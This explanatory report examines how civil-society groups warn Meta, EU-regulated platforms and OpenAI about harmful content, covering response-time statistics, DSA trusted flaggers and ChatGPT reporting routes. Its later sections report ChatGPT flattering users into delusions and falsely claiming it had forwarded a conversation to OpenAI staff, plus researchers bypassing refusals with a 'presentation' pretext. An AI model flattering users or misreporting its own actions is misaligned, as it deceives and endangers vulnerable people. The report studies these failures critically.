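
Meta's answer to the Board was *Measuring Performance of the Trusted Partner Channel* (2025), which compares the second quarters of 2022 and 2024.

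| | Q2 2022 | Q2 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Items reported | over 11,800 | over 49,200 |
| Cases resolved within five days | 69% | 81% |
| Median time to final response | 1.02 days | 0.87 days |
| Items sent to the Content Policy team | over 40 | over 600 |

The median fell by less than four hours, but the number of items quadrupled over the same period. Meta attributes the lower median to training for partners, better tools and simpler procedures. It also says reports rose in every region, partly because of the wars in Ukraine, Ethiopia and Gaza.

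### How a one-day median fits with waits of months

Meta measures the time from receiving a case to sending the partner a final response. In the second quarter of 2024, the median was 0.87 days, meaning half the cases took less time than that. Another 31% took up to five days, and 19% took longer. The median would be the same whether the slowest 19% took six days or 232, but the average would be much higher if they took 232.

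The earlier figures support what partners told Internews in 2022 and early 2023. Meta told Internews that it generally expected to deal with reports within one to five days, and called the bad experiences in the review "outliers". Yet 31% of cases in the second quarter of 2022 took longer than five days. One partner who frequently submitted reports estimated that most got an answer within five days but about 20% took weeks or got none, which is close to the share that Meta later published for 2024.

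The number of slow cases has probably grown, though their share has fallen. Meta told Internews that the channel received about 1,000 escalations a month, or 3,000 a quarter, which suggests that a typical case in 2022 contained about four items. If that ratio held, there were about 12,500 cases in the second quarter of 2024, and the number that took more than five days would then have risen from about 900 to about 2,400. Meta has not published the number of cases, so this is a rough estimate.

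Partners also vary in how often they report, from daily to once or twice a year, and Internews found that a small number of them produced much of the volume. In an extreme hypothetical case, 20 busy partners file 810 reports between them and get an answer to each within a day, while 190 others file one report each and wait two months. Meta could then truthfully announce that it had resolved 81% of cases within five days, with a median of under a day, even though about 90% of partners had waited two months. Nobody outside Meta knows how closely the real distribution resembles this one.

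Meta's definitions do not account for some of the worst experiences. Meta does not explain how it treats a case that never gets a final response. An email from an unregistered address would not count if nobody received it. It is also unclear whether Meta counts the reports that partners send to employees on Signal, which may be among the quickest to get a response.

Internews had asked Meta to publish targets for average and maximum response times and to report its results against them. Meta has published neither a target nor a maximum response time. It gives figures by region but not by language, and its regions are as large as Africa and Asia, so fast responses in one country could hide slow ones in another. For the same reason, Facebook's claim in 2017 that reports took six hours on average was of little use to people reporting posts in Burmese.

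A breakdown by language would also help show where reviewers misunderstand reports. One partner described posts telling readers to "kiss" a named person, which in that setting meant to kill them. The partner said Meta was not interested, even after an explanation. Wrongful removals are a related worry, since partners also use the channel to get legitimate content restored. In *Meta*, a letter to the company, the UN Special Rapporteur on Human Rights Defenders expressed concern that Meta's moderation could disproportionately affect what human rights defenders post in underrepresented languages, particularly during conflicts.

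Response times also don't show whether Meta made the right decision, although the Board had asked about effectiveness as well as speed. A quick reply wrongly saying that a death threat breaks no rules would still improve Meta's median. The closest measure of effectiveness is the share of items that reviewers sent to the Content Policy team, which rose from about one in 300 to one in 80. Meta takes this as a sign that partners have become better at finding new harms that its rules do not cover. Reviewers may also have begun to pass on cases they would once have closed themselves. In either case, a larger share of items reached people who could change the rules, but Meta does not say how many rules they changed.

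### The programme since January 2025

In January 2025 Meta relaxed its rules on hateful conduct to allow more discussion of subjects such as immigration and gender. It also began to rely on user reports before acting on less severe violations, and to use its automated systems mainly for illegal or very harmful material, such as terrorism, child exploitation and fraud. Meta (2026) says it now generally needs much more confidence that a post breaks the rules before removing it. Reports from outsiders therefore matter more, but partners can get fewer kinds of hateful post removed. Meta may still search for hateful conduct by default in countries in crisis, as it did in Libya.

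The programme itself continued, and in 2025 partners reported harmful content from more than 20 countries and territories, including Sudan, Kenya, Cambodia and Venezuela. Meta also kept its rule on misinformation that could lead to violence, for which it relies on partners' judgement. It told the Oversight Board that its enforcement of this rule had not changed, even as it replaced professional fact-checkers in the United States with notes written by users.

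However, the number of removals Meta attributed to the programme fell from more than 100,000 in 2024 to a little over 60,000 in 2025. The looser rules may account for part of the fall. Partners may also have sent fewer reports, or Meta may have rejected more of them. It is impossible to tell these explanations apart because Meta has not published the number of reports for 2025, or response times for any period after the second quarter of 2024.

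Partners may also have had less money for the work. In 2025, the Trump administration cut 83% of the programmes run by USAID, which had funded some of the most active partners. The timing suggests the cuts could have contributed to the fall in removals, but no published evidence links the two.

Working with Meta has also become politically riskier for groups with American funding. In November 2026 the US administration published a large collection of USAID files, presenting them as proof that previous governments had "weaponized" the agency. *USAID files show Biden admin involvement with social media companies* (King, 2026) reports that the files include emails asking Facebook to remove content that threatened a partner agency in Libya and staff of a USAID programme in Sudan. It also describes a draft proposal to give USAID's local partners better access to Facebook. Many Trusted Partners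 keep their role secret because they fear reprisals at home, and they now have reason to worry about what their funders' records contain.

Partners' warnings about the eastern Democratic Republic of Congo in 2025 had a better result than the earlier warnings in Myanmar. As the M23 armed group seized territory, partners told Meta that violence was escalating and that communities might turn on one another. Meta says this led it to designate the situation in the country a crisis, under a protocol that lets it bring in extra measures quickly. It reviewed the keywords it used to detect dangerous posts, gave reviewers new guidance and consulted partners about false claims that could get people hurt. This is Meta's own account, however, and it gives no dates for the warning or the decision. Meta's staff had also already been following the conflict since 2021.

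### Reports about Meta's own chatbots

Meta has not announced that partners can use the channel to report harmful answers from its AI chatbots. Its list of what partners can report includes links to photos, videos, stories, reels, accounts, pages and groups on Facebook and Instagram. The list is not exhaustive, so staff may accept a chatbot report, but no published case shows them doing so.

Partners can report AI-generated material once somebody posts it, and Meta says they were good at spotting misuse of AI content during the 2024 elections. They can send Meta the link to a fake video of a candidate, and Meta can delete it. If Meta's assistant gives someone a wrong medicine dose in a private chat, there is normally no public link to send, and the actions that Meta described to Internews, such as removing a post or disabling an account, would not correct the error. Someone on the escalations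 team would have to pass the report to the people who build the model, and Meta has not described a procedure for this.

In 2024, Meta consulted more than 40 partners in 20 countries on subjects including chatbots, but it has not published what they said or what it changed as a result. Partners have had mixed experiences of such consultations. In 2018, one partner gave Meta a list of requirements for a safer reporting tool. Meta did not respond until it had a working prototype, and five years later the partner told Internews that its staff barely used the tool and still sent reports through messaging apps.

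## The EU's trusted flaggers: priority by law, and its limits for chatbots

Meta can change or close its Trusted Partner programme at any time, whereas in the European Union the Digital Services Act (DSA) obliges all but the smallest online platforms to prioritise reports from certified organisations, called trusted flaggers. Regulators can enforce this duty, but it covers only illegal content. Lawmakers wrote the rule for services such as social networks and marketplaces, and it probably doesn't require chatbot developers to prioritise anyone's reports.

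### From notice to decision

Article 16 of the DSA lets anyone report illegal material and requires the company to respond, rights that activists in Myanmar did not have. Every hosting service, meaning a service that stores material its users provide, must offer an easy electronic way to report specific items as illegal. A full notice explains why the item is illegal, gives its exact location and the sender's name and email address, and states that the sender believes in good faith that the notice is accurate. People who report child sexual abuse material can leave out their names. The company must confirm receipt, decide carefully and not arbitrarily, and tell the sender what it decided and how to challenge the decision.

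Companies also have a legal reason to read these notices. Heise's *Digital Services Act* explains that platforms are not liable for what their users post as long as they follow the rules and check reported content. A company that ignores a precise notice of plainly illegal content can lose this protection. Even so, Meta needed pressure from the regulator to improve its reporting tools. The European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta's commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content* announces that Facebook and Instagram will give EU users easily accessible ways to report content and to complain about decisions.

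Article 22 gives priority to notices from trusted flaggers. To gain this status, an organisation applies to the Digital Services Coordinator, the national regulator for the DSA, in the country where it is established. It must show expertise in finding illegal content, independence from platforms, and diligent, accurate and objective work. According to the European Commission's *Trusted flaggers under the Digital Services Act (DSA)*, only organisations based in the EU can apply, but platforms must honour the status across the EU. Priority applies only to notices within a flagger's defined area of expertise. HateAid, a German group that supports targets of online abuse, gained the status in June 2025 for illegal speech and cyber violence, including cyber violence against women.

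Platforms must then handle a flagger's notices first and decide on them "without undue delay", though the law sets no deadline in hours or days. Every year the flagger publishes a report on the notices it sent, the kinds of content they concerned and what the platforms did. A platform that receives many inaccurate or poorly supported notices from one flagger must tell the regulator, which can investigate and suspend the flagger's status in the meantime. The regulator must let the flagger respond to its findings before revoking the status, as the Belgian regulator BIPT explains.

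Platforms give priority to notices from trusted flaggers, but they still decide whether the content is illegal, and a flagger cannot order them to remove anything. The system does not cover harmful content that is legal. For example, a chatbot answer that gives ten times the right dose of a fever medicine could kill a child, but a wrong answer is often not illegal. Meta's Trusted Partners, by contrast, can also report legal content that breaks Meta's own rules.

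### Ninety flaggers and a thousandth of the notices

The first trusted flaggers gained their status in 2024. A year later, half of the EU's member states still had none, according to *Web content checkers still missing from half of EU member states* (Kroet, 2025). There were over 70 flaggers in May 2026, according to *Commission seeks feedback on draft trusted flaggers guidelines* (European Commission, 2026), and 90 in 22 member states by 6 November, according to *EU Border Agency Frontex Tests the Limits of Europe's Trusted Flagger Rules* (Jahangir, 2026). Germany, the largest member state, had certified only four when Heise looked at the system.

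Many of these organisations are child protection hotlines, anti-discrimination groups, fact-checkers and consumer organisations, similar to the local groups that warned Facebook and Meta. Others are copyright holders and private anti-piracy firms. About a third of the flaggers on the European Commission's list in spring 2026 had intellectual property as an area of expertise.

Trusted flaggers send only around 0.1% of the notices that very large online platforms receive, according to the Commission's draft guidelines as cited by Euroconsumers (2026), a group of consumer organisations. Very large platforms are those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Many smaller platforms receive very few notices from trusted flaggers or none, according to the German digital industry association BVDW (2026).

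The percentage understates what flaggers do, because one notice can cover many items. Debunk.org, a Lithuanian NGO that tracks disinformation and scams, sent Meta 1,468 reports between April and December 2025. They covered 26,255 Facebook pages, about 18 per report, according to the NGO's *2025 Yearly Report of Trusted Flagger Work*. Still, if only one notice in a thousand comes from a flagger, a very large platform can hardly blame a staff shortage for taking weeks to handle one.

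Voluntary schemes continue alongside the legal one. *Publication of a study on trusted flaggers and Commission's draft guidelines* (Radel-Cormann, 2026) reports that a study the Commission published in May 2026 identified 47 voluntary schemes. Platforms ran 31, including Meta's Trusted Partners and YouTube's Priority Flaggers; civil society groups ran 12; and governmental organisations ran four. These schemes often chose members by reputation, without the common criteria that the DSA now sets.

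For organisations outside the EU, a voluntary scheme is the only way to get priority. The Kenyan clinic network in the earlier example could not become a trusted flagger. It could send an ordinary notice under Article 16 or ask a European flagger to take up its case, but either route would require showing that the content broke EU law or a member state's law. The platform could also respond by blocking the content only in Europe. In the *Joint submission from Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) and ARTICLE 19* (2026), two free-expression groups urge the Commission to ensure that the legal scheme does not sideline non-EU groups. They cite no case in which this has happened, and there is little evidence either way.

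### What flaggers report about their own results

The French association e-Enfance runs 3018, a helpline for young people facing harassment, blackmail or the sharing of intimate images. According to e-Enfance's *Transparency Report 2025*, it asked companies 4,150 times that year to remove content or accounts. Of these requests, 1,946 counted as trusted flagger notices. Another 2,199, more than half, concerned private messaging services, where Article 22 does not apply.

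The table shows the results for nine services, with removal rates calculated from the association's counts.

| Service | Notices | Removals | Share removed | Channel for flaggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 1,021 | 845 | 83% | Dedicated portal |
| Telegram | 36 | 29 | 81% | Dedicated form or email |
| Instagram | 326 | 181 | 56% | Dedicated portal |
| Blogger | 63 | 34 | 54% | Dedicated form or email |
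| Discord | 44 | 20 | 45% | Dedicated portal |
| Snapchat | 227 | 97 | 43% | Dedicated form or email |
| YouTube | 52 | 18 | 35% | Dedicated form or email |
| X | 65 | 15 | 23% | General form that mentions flaggers |
| Roblox | 7 | 0 | 0% | General form that mentions flaggers |

Together the nine services removed 67% of what e-Enfance reported. Without TikTok, which received more than half of the notices, the share falls to 48%. A dedicated portal does not guarantee removal. Discord has one and removed less than half of what was reported to it, while Telegram, which only has a form or email address for flaggers, removed most of the small number of items reported to it.

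Debunk.org reports that Meta took action in 1,465 of 1,468 cases (99.8%), whereas Instagram, which Meta also owns, removed only 56% of what e-Enfance reported. The type of content probably explains much of the gap. Debunk.org looked for advertisements that break Meta's own rules and traced networks of pages promoting the same fraudulent websites, so each report included a pattern that was hard to dispute. By contrast, a humiliating post about a teenager may look harmless to a reviewer who doesn't know who she is or what her classmates have already done to her.

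Response times also varied. Meta took an average of 75.4 hours to decide on Debunk.org's reports, but the weekly average ranged from 7.4 to 332.8 hours (almost two weeks). e-Enfance had some notices answered within hours, while others took weeks or got no response. Neither result is directly comparable with the median Meta published for its Trusted Partners.

Both organisations are reporting on their own work and have an interest in showing that it matters. Their figures also contain errors. The French report gives Blogger a removal rate of 70%, but 34 removals out of 63 notices is 54%. More seriously, removal rates don't measure whether the content was illegal. A rate of 99.8% could mean that Debunk.org's notices are almost always right, or that Meta has stopped checking them closely.

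The DSA gives trusted flaggers priority but no funding, and the work takes a lot of a charity's time. The 3018 team spends 60 to 75 minutes on each report, so its 1,946 flagger notices would have taken about 1,900 to 2,400 hours.

### Six kinds of channel and a draft rulebook

Some of that time goes on dealing with each platform's own system. e-Enfance sorts the channels it uses into six levels. At the top, Meta, TikTok, Discord and eBay have portals that recognise trusted flaggers and let them follow a notice or appeal. Snapchat and Google have a special form or address but don't show a notice's progress. Shein has only a general contact point, while X and Reddit have a general form that mentions trusted flaggers. The forms on Temu and Twitch don't mention them, so a priority notice may end up among the ordinary ones. At the bottom, a few sites have no working way to report anything.

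Platforms also ask for different evidence, such as an account ID, a screenshot or a link, and requirements sometimes differ within the same platform. Some platforms then reply only that they have taken "appropriate measures", so the helpline can't tell a child whether the images are gone.

Germany's federation of consumer organisations has similar complaints, according to Heise. Fraudsters create advertisements automatically in bulk, but the federation has to report them by hand, in one case through a form that accepts only ten entries. Facebook took seven days to react to a fake animal sanctuary selling cheap goods at a large markup. AliExpress deleted nothing after three reports in 2025, including one about a toy banned from sale in the EU. The federation has filed a complaint about Google with the German regulator.

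The Commission published draft guidelines on 29 May 2026 that address many of these problems. According to BVDW's response, the draft's recommendations include dedicated and adequately staffed channels, automated links between flaggers' and platforms' computer systems, and faster average handling than for other notices about the same type of content. BVDW objects that Article 22 requires companies to give flaggers' notices priority but lets each company decide how. It also wants speed measured by the median so that a few difficult cases don't distort the figure, but this would hide long waits, as Meta's median does.

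The guidelines were not final by mid-November 2026. The European Commission had planned to adopt them in the second half of the year, but Jahangir still described them as a draft on 18 November. The EU's digital regulators held their regular meeting the next day. The summary from the European Board for Digital Services (2026) lists discussions of scams, election guidelines and a crisis protocol, but does not mention an adopted text on flaggers. The guidelines will not be legally binding even when they are final.

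### The free-speech objection

Some critics see trusted flaggers as a form of censorship. The Brussels Signal opinion piece *Brussels is finishing its censorship machine* (2026) argues that the DSA requires flaggers to be independent of platforms but not of governments, so a ministry could use the priority channel to get posts removed without the safeguards of a formal order. EFF and ARTICLE 19 make the more cautious point that platforms may check a flagger's claims less thoroughly than other people's. In Tech Policy Press' *Building Trust in the Digital Service Act's Trusted Flaggers*, the commentator Kerkhof adds that platforms may feel pressure because a regulator backs the flagger.

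Defenders of the system reply that flaggers have no power to remove anything, and that a careless one can lose its status. The French results support the first point. X left up 50 of the 65 items that e-Enfance reported, so it did not treat the notices as orders. None of the 90 flaggers in November 2026 was a police force or EU agency, although a few were public bodies such as financial supervisors.

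These replies are more convincing for a children's helpline than for a government agency. On 27 October 2026 the Commission proposed that Frontex, the EU's border agency, should monitor social media and seek trusted flagger status. Frontex could also ask national authorities to order platforms to remove content. According to Jahangir, 28 rights organisations asked the Commission to withdraw the plan, because platforms would come to treat the agency's notices as disguised orders. They point to the Commission's own draft guidelines, which recommend that authorities that can issue removal orders should not also be flaggers. Frontex would only request such orders, so the plan may technically comply with that recommendation, but platforms would have the same difficulty telling a request from a threat.

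The Global Network Initiative (GNI 2026) warns that government flaggers would combine company moderators' private discretion with the state's coercive power. It wants platforms to publish the shares of flagger notices they act on and reject, with separate figures for government-linked flaggers. This data would help settle the dispute. If platforms accepted nearly all of a ministry's notices but only half of a helpline's, the critics would have strong evidence.

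Flaggers have also become targets in the political conflict. REspect!, the first German organisation to gain the status, faced hatred and ridicule. In December 2025 the US government imposed visa restrictions on leaders of HateAid and several other people. Heise, which calls them sanctions, reports that two HateAid activists were affected. The restrictions do not change HateAid's status, which depends on the German regulator. But they could limit its influence, since most of the largest platforms are based in the United States and the activists from Myanmar had to travel there to speak to the people in charge. EFF and ARTICLE 19, both critics of the priority system, want the guidelines to recognise that NGOs take risks as flaggers and need protection from abusive campaigns.

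### Whether Article 22 covers ChatGPT

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine. It was the first generative AI service to enter the DSA's strictest tier, according to the law firm Slaughter and May (2026). OpenAI must comply by January 2027. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) notes that ChatGPT's search function had 159.1 million users in the EU, more than three times the threshold for designation.

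Trusted flagger status probably gives an organisation no priority with OpenAI. Article 22 binds providers of online platforms, which the DSA defines separately from search engines. Very large platforms and very large search engines must all assess risks, undergo audits and give researchers access to data, but the duty towards flaggers is in a part of the law that covers only platforms. This conclusion rests on the wording of the DSA, and a court could read it differently.

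Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, offer a way round the problem. They argue that ChatGPT is a hybrid, part search engine and part online platform. Under the DSA, a platform is a hosting service that stores information at a user's request and makes it available to the public. The argument applies this definition to three parts of ChatGPT:

- Answers do not meet it, because the model writes them and users do not provide them.
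- Prompts meet the first half. Users supply them and expect to find them in their chat history, but other people normally cannot see them. A user can share a conversation through a link, but ChatGPT has no public directory of shared conversations.
- Custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that paying users build with their own instructions and files, can meet both halves. Their makers can publish them in ChatGPT, where any registered user can search for them and open them.

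The argument about custom GPTs is persuasive but not conclusive. The DSA exempts a minor feature that cannot work without the main service, and OpenAI could argue that custom GPTs qualify. The Commission has also called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" in a different sense. According to Vermeulen and Lemoine, it meant that ChatGPT combines web search with a chat function that doesn't always search the web.

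If Lorente and Gardhouse are right, Article 22 already applies to public custom GPTs, since it does not depend on the 45 million threshold. HateAid could report one whose instructions contained illegal hate speech, and OpenAI would have to give that notice priority. The law would still not cover an ordinary answer in a private chat, just as it did not cover the 2,199 requests e-Enfance made about private messages. The law's coverage could change as products do. Lorente and Gardhouse note that Meta has begun to share some users' chatbot conversations publicly, which arguably brings its chatbot within the definition of a platform.

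Flaggers do have priority when someone posts AI-generated material on a social network. Debunk.org found advertisements for an illegal gambling game that used deepfakes of the footballer Cristiano Ronaldo, and Meta removed thousands of pages that promoted the game. A flagger can also report an image that Grok, the chatbot built into X, has posted there, and the Commission is investigating X over Grok's sexualised images. But the notice goes to the platform. If another company developed the tool that made the deepfake, Article 22 does nothing to alert that company, and people can keep using the tool to make more.

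### Other openings from January 2027

The designation gives civil society other ways to influence OpenAI, and some of them suit chatbots better than Article 22 does. Article 34 requires OpenAI to assess every year the risks its service creates for society, including risks to public health, children and mental well-being. These risks can arise from legal answers. A clinic that found a pattern of wrong doses in the chatbot's answers could argue that the assessment should cover it. OpenAI must also assess risks before it launches any feature likely to have a critical effect on them, so a group that foresees harm would have a reason to raise it before the launch.

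The assessment covers risks within the EU, so dangerous answers in Swahili count only as far as they affect people in the EU. It is also uncertain how much of ChatGPT the assessment must cover, because the designation is based on the search function. Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system", which OpenAI would then also have to assess.

Recital 90 of the DSA, part of the explanatory text before the articles, says companies should consult civil society organisations and representatives of affected groups about these risks "where appropriate". A recital creates no duty by itself, so OpenAI could decide whom to consult. Trusted flaggers would be obvious candidates, but EFF and ARTICLE 19 warn against relying too heavily on what flaggers see. Individual reports reveal little about risks that come from the design of a service, such as the way it selects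 and ranks information.

Researchers gain stronger rights. Once a regulator has vetted them, they can request internal data under Article 40 to study risks to society or to check whether OpenAI's measures against those risks work. AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin NGO, is already using this route to investigate whether Google's AI summaries draw readers away from news sites. Researchers at non-profit organisations can also obtain publicly accessible data without vetting, but this will help less with a chatbot than with a social network because most chatbot conversations are private.

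None of these duties requires OpenAI to answer a particular group about a particular warning. A helpline that finds a dangerous answer in ChatGPT still has to use OpenAI's own reporting routes, which include a form for illegal content in the EU.

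## Reports to OpenAI about harmful ChatGPT answers

OpenAI has not announced a priority channel like Meta's, so NGOs use the same reporting routes as any other user. The best-known warnings of 2025 and 2026 reached the company in other ways, such as emails to its chief executive, published tests and a panel of advisers that OpenAI chose.

### The button, the form and the support chat

The quickest route is inside ChatGPT. A user taps the thumbs-down icon under an answer, selects "Safety or Legal concern" and follows the prompts, as OpenAI explains in its help pages. Because the user starts from the answer itself, OpenAI should be able to see which one the report concerns. People can also report custom GPTs, advertisements and conversations that someone has shared by link. They can report a shared conversation without signing in, according to OpenAI's *How do I report harmful or illegal content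 in a shared link?*

The web form, OpenAI's *Report Content*, is for illegal content and violations of OpenAI's policies. People reporting content give its web address, if it has one, and name the law they think it breaks if they believe it is illegal. They should then get a message confirming receipt. If OpenAI acts on a policy violation, it promises to notify the "content owner". This suits custom GPTs better than chatbot answers, which nobody owns in the same way. OpenAI does not promise to tell the person who reported the content what it decided.

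People in the EU can also contact OpenAI through an AI support chat or by phone. In *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*, OpenAI asks them to write in English and says that if they must use another language, it will run the message through translation tools and reply in English. ChatGPT's search function had about 185.6 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to September 2026, and most of them live in countries where English is not an official language. Translation tools would probably translate a wrong medicine dose correctly, but they might lose the meaning of a threat or euphemism that depends on local usage.

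Some people use OpenAI's models through another company's app. In *To Implement AI Responsibly, Third-Party Deployments Must Require Safeguards* (2024), the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, looked at My AI, a Snapchat chatbot built on OpenAI's technology. In-app reports about the chatbot's answers went only to Snapchat, and OpenAI did not require Snapchat to pass them on. OpenAI's guidance for app builders on child sexual abuse material now covers user reporting, according to EconoTimes' *ChatGPT May Warn Over CSAM Requests; Repeated Violations Could End Accounts*.

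OpenAI publishes some data on the reports it receives from the EU. According to its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, reviewers check each report, act under a different category if it fits better, and close the report if they find no violation. Like Meta, OpenAI gives its response times as medians, but its method can hide even more. For a broad category such as the protection of minors, it takes the median of the subcategories' medians and ignores how many reports each contains. If two subcategories with ten reports each had medians of one and two hours, and a third with 1,000 reports had a median of 300 hours, OpenAI would publish a figure of two hours for the whole category.

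### Twenty reports from a Dublin account

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit that campaigns against online harm, tested the web form in September 2025. Its researchers created an account for a fictional 13-year-old girl in Dublin. On 16 September they held two conversations with ChatGPT, one about self-harm and suicide and the other about eating disorders. They chose the 20 most harmful answers and reported them separately the next day.

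CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* records only one reply from OpenAI over the following two weeks, sent on 24 September, a week after the reports. A real 13-year-old could not have told from it which report OpenAI was answering, whether a person or a program had processed that report, or whether the company would do anything about the chatbot's behaviour. The reply also included no way to take the matter further.

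The test is weak evidence of how often OpenAI generally replies to reports. One person sent every report from one account on one day, so staff could reasonably have merged them into a single case and answered once. Even if staff handled each report separately, one reply in 20 would be consistent with a true reply rate from under 1% to about 25%. Some replies may have come after the researchers stopped checking. OpenAI may also have examined the answers and used them to improve the model without replying.

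In some cases the researchers overcame ChatGPT's reluctance by saying that the material was for a presentation. This is relevant to how safe the chatbot was, but it hardly excuses OpenAI's failure to respond. Reports about suicide from a child's account should be a high priority for any company, and sending an automatic receipt with a case number takes very little effort. OpenAI may still have complied with the law, because the DSA's rules on notices may not cover a harmful answer in a private chat.

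CCDH got more of a response when it acted under its own name. It had published an earlier test of ChatGPT's advice to teenagers in August 2025, and OpenAI replied that its work was "ongoing" (FOX 29, *ChatGPT gave dangerous advice to teens in watchdog test, new report finds*). The group released its findings on the form in late October, while the European Commission was deciding whether to put ChatGPT under stricter rules (Brandstätter, 2025, *ChatGPT’s reporting system fails to protect child users, advocacy group warns*). There seems to be no comparable test in Swahili, Burmese or any other language that OpenAI's reviewers would have to translate.

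### Strange emails and a flattering update

In March 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other company leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe to them. Altman forwarded the messages to colleagues and asked them to investigate, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

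The people who wrote these emails were not complaining, and would have had no reason to press a thumbs-down button. The emails were a warning because there were many of them and they sounded similar. OpenAI could not easily check how common such conversations were, because its investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and not yet for signs of psychological distress.

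A month later OpenAI overrode a warning from its own staff. It was preparing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and had tested several versions on a sample of users. Users preferred a version called HH internally and were more likely to return to it daily. But the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH did not seem right, because it flattered users and did too much to keep them talking. Staff opened a Slack channel to discuss the problem. OpenAI still released HH on 25 April.

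OpenAI explained in a post-mortem on 2 May that some expert testers had told it the model's behaviour seemed slightly wrong, but that its formal evaluations and its trial with users had both looked good. None of those evaluations measured sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree. This gap was avoidable, because OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022. OpenAI gave the favourable results more weight than the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

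The thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons were part of the cause because OpenAI had used the ratings as an extra training signal, which weakened the signals that had kept flattery in check. The button users press to report a dangerous answer therefore also helped teach the model to please them. Users may like an answer at the time even if it slowly harms them, so adding up the ratings can hide those from the few people who noticed a problem.

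OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour or personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the metrics are good. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing, measure sycophancy directly and let some users try updates early. These changes address the right failure because they make testers' unease a formal part of the launch decision. Outsiders cannot tell how often testers have since stopped or delayed a launch.

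OpenAI decided to withdraw the update within two days of the complaints online. However, it went back to the version from late March, which Altman counted among the updates that were too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company wanted to keep that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. People prone to delusions therefore went on using a model that OpenAI already knew was too agreeable.

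### Allan Brooks and the Human Line Project

Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter from the Toronto area, had his crisis in May 2025, after the withdrawal. Over three weeks, ChatGPT convinced him that he had invented a mathematical formula that could break the internet, and advised him to alert national security agencies. He began to doubt the discovery after describing it to Google's chatbot, Gemini. Brooks later gave the whole conversation to Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, who published an analysis of it in October 2025.

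Brooks tried to warn OpenAI twice. He first asked ChatGPT to report what had happened, and it replied that it had sent the conversation to people at the company for review. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT could not do this. A false acknowledgement can do more damage than silence, because someone who believes their report has arrived has no reason to send another. Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support service and received several automated messages before he reached a person. Adler recommended that chatbots answer honestly about what they can do, and that support teams have the staff and training to recognise this kind of report.

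Adler also ran a sample of about 200 messages from ChatGPT to Brooks through classifiers that OpenAI had developed with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. More than 85% of the messages showed unwavering agreement, and more than 90% affirmed how special Brooks was. OpenAI therefore had tools that could have flagged the conversation as it happened, though Adler did not know whether the company was using them. He analysed only one conversation, chosen because it went badly, so his percentages do not show how ChatGPT responded to most users.

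In Quebec, Etienne Brisson started the Human Line Project in 2025 after a relative had a mental health crisis involving a chatbot. The project collects accounts from people with similar experiences and from their families, and offers them peer support. Brooks became involved in the project. Within months it had gathered more than a hundred accounts. A support agent can dismiss one strange message as an isolated case more easily than a hundred that follow the same course. But the people who contact the project choose to do so, and their accounts alone cannot show how often chatbots cause such crises or whether a person would have become ill anyway.

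OpenAI's data suggest that few of these cases come to anyone's attention. After August 2025 the company analysed a sample of conversations and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, equivalent to 560,000 people. Many of them may have been ill already, so this is not a count of people ChatGPT harmed. By then The New York Times had found nearly 50 mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, in which nine people went to hospital and three died. There is very little published evidence on how such warnings reached the company from outside North America.

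OpenAI made its main repair in August 2025, about five months after the emails to Altman, when it released GPT-5. The new model flattered users less and pushed back against delusional thinking. OpenAI also began to search conversations for talk of suicide and self-harm. That month the parents of Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who had died by suicide, sued the company, and OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. Psychiatrists at Stanford and the advocacy group Common Sense Media found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems, but it still missed harmful patterns that built up over many messages. OpenAI received so many warnings at once that it is impossible to say which led to the repair.

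OpenAI has since worked on finding failures that nobody reports. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how AI models read past conversations in several languages, looked for users whose mood got worse and judged whether ChatGPT was responsible. The conversations they flagged were about twice as likely as others to contain a breach of OpenAI's rules for its models. A helpline could not read that many conversations. But the method would probably work poorly in a case like Brooks's, because a man who thinks he has made a historic discovery is delighted while the delusion lasts. It also covers only people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and CCDH had switched that setting off.

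### Advisers and the planned adult mode

OpenAI also asks for warnings. On 14 October 2025 it announced an Expert Council on Well-Being and AI, a panel of eight researchers and other specialists who advise the company, pose questions and help define healthy interactions with AI, according to OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025). It also consults a Global Physician Network. Together, the two groups draw on more than 250 specialists from 60 countries, according to OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025). These specialists come from a wider range of countries than most of the warnings described here, but OpenAI chooses them, and they can only advise.

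On the day it announced the council, Altman said that verified adults would soon be able to have erotic conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI had banned such uses in 2021, after employees worried about people who grew dependent on Replika, a companion app that ran on its technology. Critics of the plan included the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an American advocacy group. Altman replied that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world", as Fortune (2025) reported.

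The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's own advisory council also opposed the plan, unanimously, after the company briefed its members in January 2026. They warned that AI-generated erotica could make users emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that minors would get access to it. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* reports that one member, citing suicides among people attached to ChatGPT, warned of a "sexy suicide coach". In the company's tests, its age detection at one point mistook about 12% of under-age users for adults, which would have let them in.

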